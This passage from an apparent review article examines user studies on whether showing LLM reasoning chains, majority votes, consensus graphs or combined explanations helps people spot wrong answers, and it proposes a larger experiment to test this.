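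Contradictions can also lead people to investigate. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people questioned ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer.

Of the 308 participants in the main experiment, 189 never clicked on a source, so a developer who adds sources to a combined explanation should expect many readers to ignore them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people click more.

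### A majority chain with an agreement score

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a plain chain and a display based on voting. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, multi-hop and logic problems in six formats, then added one error to some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university courses looked for errors in all six formats.

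In the voting format, the model samples five chains and the reader sees one that reached the majority answer, with a score for how many agreed. Every step shown comes from that one chain, so this isn't a combined explanation. The other formats are a direct answer, a plain chain, a plan followed by its solution, a series of sub-questions, and a general template filled in for the problem.

| Format | Error located | False alarms | Reliance (1–5) | Preferred overall |
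|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain chain | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Majority chain with score | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan and solution | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 11 |
| Template | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 7 |

Participants located 73.2% of the errors in the majority chains and 95.5% of those in the plain chains. Both figures leave out cases where the participant didn't name a step. With those included, the rates are 65% and 88%. People noticed that something was wrong about equally often in the two formats, so the gap lies in finding the faulty step. Nobody chose the majority chain as the most helpful format overall. (Five of the 50 saw no difference between the formats.)

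The gap in false alarms, 12.5% compared with 7.7%, means little, because one more false alarm on the plain chains would have raised their rate to 11.5%. The gap in locating errors is more substantial. If all the judgements were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

But the judgements probably weren't independent. Lim and colleagues describe the format as one majority chain, yet they count 150 judgements for it and 50 for every other format. In their appendix, they attribute the extra ratings to "per-path responses", so each participant may have judged three chains. So it is unclear whether people had more trouble with the agreement score, with having several chains to read, or with neither.

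The errors themselves are another possible cause. Only nine problems contained errors, and in the three multi-hop problems the researchers altered only the sub-question and template formats, so the results for the plain chain depend on errors in six problems. Each format had its own text, so an error could be more obvious in one format than in another. The prompts also differed, since the model wrote the majority chains after several short worked examples and the plain chains after an instruction to think step by step.

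These weaknesses also affect the paper's broader claim that people prefer formats that work badly for them. The plan-and-solution format was the most popular and had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, but that is only three more false alarms than the plain chain. People located only 12 of the 21 errors in it, which is better evidence for the claim. The sub-question format was as popular as the plain chain, and people located almost as many errors in it.

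Participants' average reliance was lower for the majority chain (3.37) than for the plain one (4.04). This doesn't rule out the risk that an agreement score makes people trust a chain too much, because all the solutions originally had the right answer and the researchers didn't vary the score while keeping the text the same. The participants' task was to find a faulty step, so the study also can't show how often an agreement score would lead someone to accept a wrong answer.

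### Graphs, vote tallies and debate transcripts

Parulekar and colleagues tested a display that does draw on several chains. Eighteen graduate students each worked through six questions about tax law, medical cases and short stories. They saw two questions in each of three formats:

- all twelve chains with a count of the votes;
- a transcript of four models debating over three rounds;
- the Reasoning Consensus graph, with the best-supported path to the majority answer and the best-supported path to the minority answer.

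Each step in the graph had a label such as "said by 8 of 12 attempts". Participants didn't know which format was the researchers' own. They picked the main point that most attempts relied on and the point where the two sides diverged, each from four options. The people who wrote the answer key had not seen the graphs.

| Measure | Graph | Votes and chains | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 82% | 82% | 79% |
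| Median minutes per question | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Median effort (1–5) | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants found the graph easiest, and 14 preferred it for future use. The difference in effort between the graph and the vote format was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$), but the difference in time was not ($p = 0.06$). Each format's accuracy is based on 72 answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two formats is roughly 12 points. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate accuracy advantage for any format.

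The comparison favored the graph in two ways. People had much less to read with the graph, because it shows two short paths while the vote format shows twelve full chains. A display with one chain from each side might have been just as quick. The first question was also about what most attempts had in common, and the graph prints beside each step how many attempts share it. Even so, people using the graph weren't more accurate than people who had to work this out from the chains.

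Parulekar and colleagues did not ask participants to judge whether the answer was correct, although their design would have allowed it. The majority answer was wrong for nine of the eighteen questions, each participant saw one right and one wrong majority in every format, and the relevant statute, story or case notes were available. Someone can correctly identify the main argument for a wrong answer and still believe that answer. The study therefore provides evidence that graphs make it easier to see how chains disagree, but not that they help people reject wrong answers.

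Another of their examples shows how such a display could help. On a tax question, twelve chains split evenly between two answers. The paths to both answers began with the same facts, but the path to the wrong one contained a mistaken value, stated by two chains, for 28% of \$33,217. A reader with a calculator can find the correct value, \$9,300.76, without reading the twelve chains.

A murder mystery also ended in a six–six tie, with one side relying on a photograph of one suspect and the other on a second suspect's motive. The graph shows what the two sides disagree about, but the reader has to go back to the story to weigh the evidence. This is closer to the position of Lee and colleagues' participants, although they had no story to consult.

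### How good a warning is disagreement?

Disagreement is a useful warning only if it occurs more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The votes that Parulekar and colleagues collected on 1,619 questions let us estimate whether it does. An interface could mark an answer as doubtful whenever it led the runner-up by less than a chosen number of percentage points.

| Rule for marking an answer as doubtful | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
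|---|---|---|
| The vote is a tie | 10% | 3% |
| The lead is under 25 points | 32% | 13% |
| The lead is under 50 points | 57% | 26% |
| The vote is not unanimous | 90% | 70% |

The third rule would flag more than half of the wrong answers and about a quarter of the right ones. That could be worthwhile if readers can check the flagged answers. If they can't, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that they will become more sceptical of right and wrong majority answers alike. The figures would differ for stronger models, which have fewer split votes.

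Even the strictest rule misses 10% of the wrong answers, because all twelve chains agreed on them. Unanimous answers in these data were right only 87.4% of the time, though a reader who sees "12 of 12" might take the answer as certain. Reading the same error several times doesn't seem to help people catch it either, since 18 of 19 people gave up a right answer after reading passages that agreed on a wrong one.

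A combined explanation can hide a disagreement between chains that would otherwise warn the reader, as MCR's did for Ben-Yehuda's father. There may be good reasons for choosing one version, and an aggregator is of little use to readers who still have to resolve every conflict themselves. But unless the explanation mentions the conflict, readers have no reason to check why that version was chosen.

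As a compromise between one smooth explanation and several separate chains, an aggregator could write a single explanation and add a note only where a disagreement affects the answer, giving the rival claim and its source. Reflect-and-rephrase does part of this by making doubtful steps visible, although Zhu and colleagues tested it only with model raters. Such a note would be most useful for a conflict the reader can settle in a minute, like the tax calculation.

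### The missing experiment

To find out whether combining chains helps people verify answers, researchers would need to show participants the same questions and answers in at least three formats: with one chain, with several chains, and with an explanation combined from those chains. Half of the answers should be wrong, and the mistakes should be the model's own, since errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to spot. Participants would judge whether each answer is right, state their confidence, and point out any step they think is wrong.

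For each question, all three formats should support the same final answer, because otherwise the combined explanation could do better just by having a better answer. This means choosing a single chain that ends in the aggregator's answer and leaving out questions that have no such chain. Each person should see a question only once, with the formats rotated between people as in the Reasoning Consensus study. A fourth group that sees only the answers would show whether any of the explanations help at all.

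The wrong answers should include some on which the chains agree and some on which they split. Showing several chains might help people when the chains split, but have no effect or even do harm when they agree. The researchers should also record reading time and explanation length, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. If the questions are factual, all participants should have the same sources.

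This experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose people reject 50% of wrong answers in one format and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the number of judgements of wrong answers in each format should be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 384.$$

If each person judges twelve answers, four in each format, including two wrong ones per format, this takes 192 people. It would take more if people tend to make the same mistake on the same question. In the Reasoning Consensus study, participants saw only 18 wrong majority answers in each format.

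Results should report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers. The next table uses invented numbers to show why. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the share of correct judgements when 50% of the answers are wrong and when 10% are wrong.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct, half wrong | Correct, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
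| One chain | 80 | 60 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Several chains | 70 | 45 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| Combined explanation | 88 | 70 | 59.0 | 82.2 |

In the experiment, where half of the answers are wrong, several chains work best and the combined explanation works worst. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, the order reverses, even though readers of the combined explanation still catch the fewest errors. The better format depends on how often the model is wrong, as with Si and colleagues' passages and explanations.
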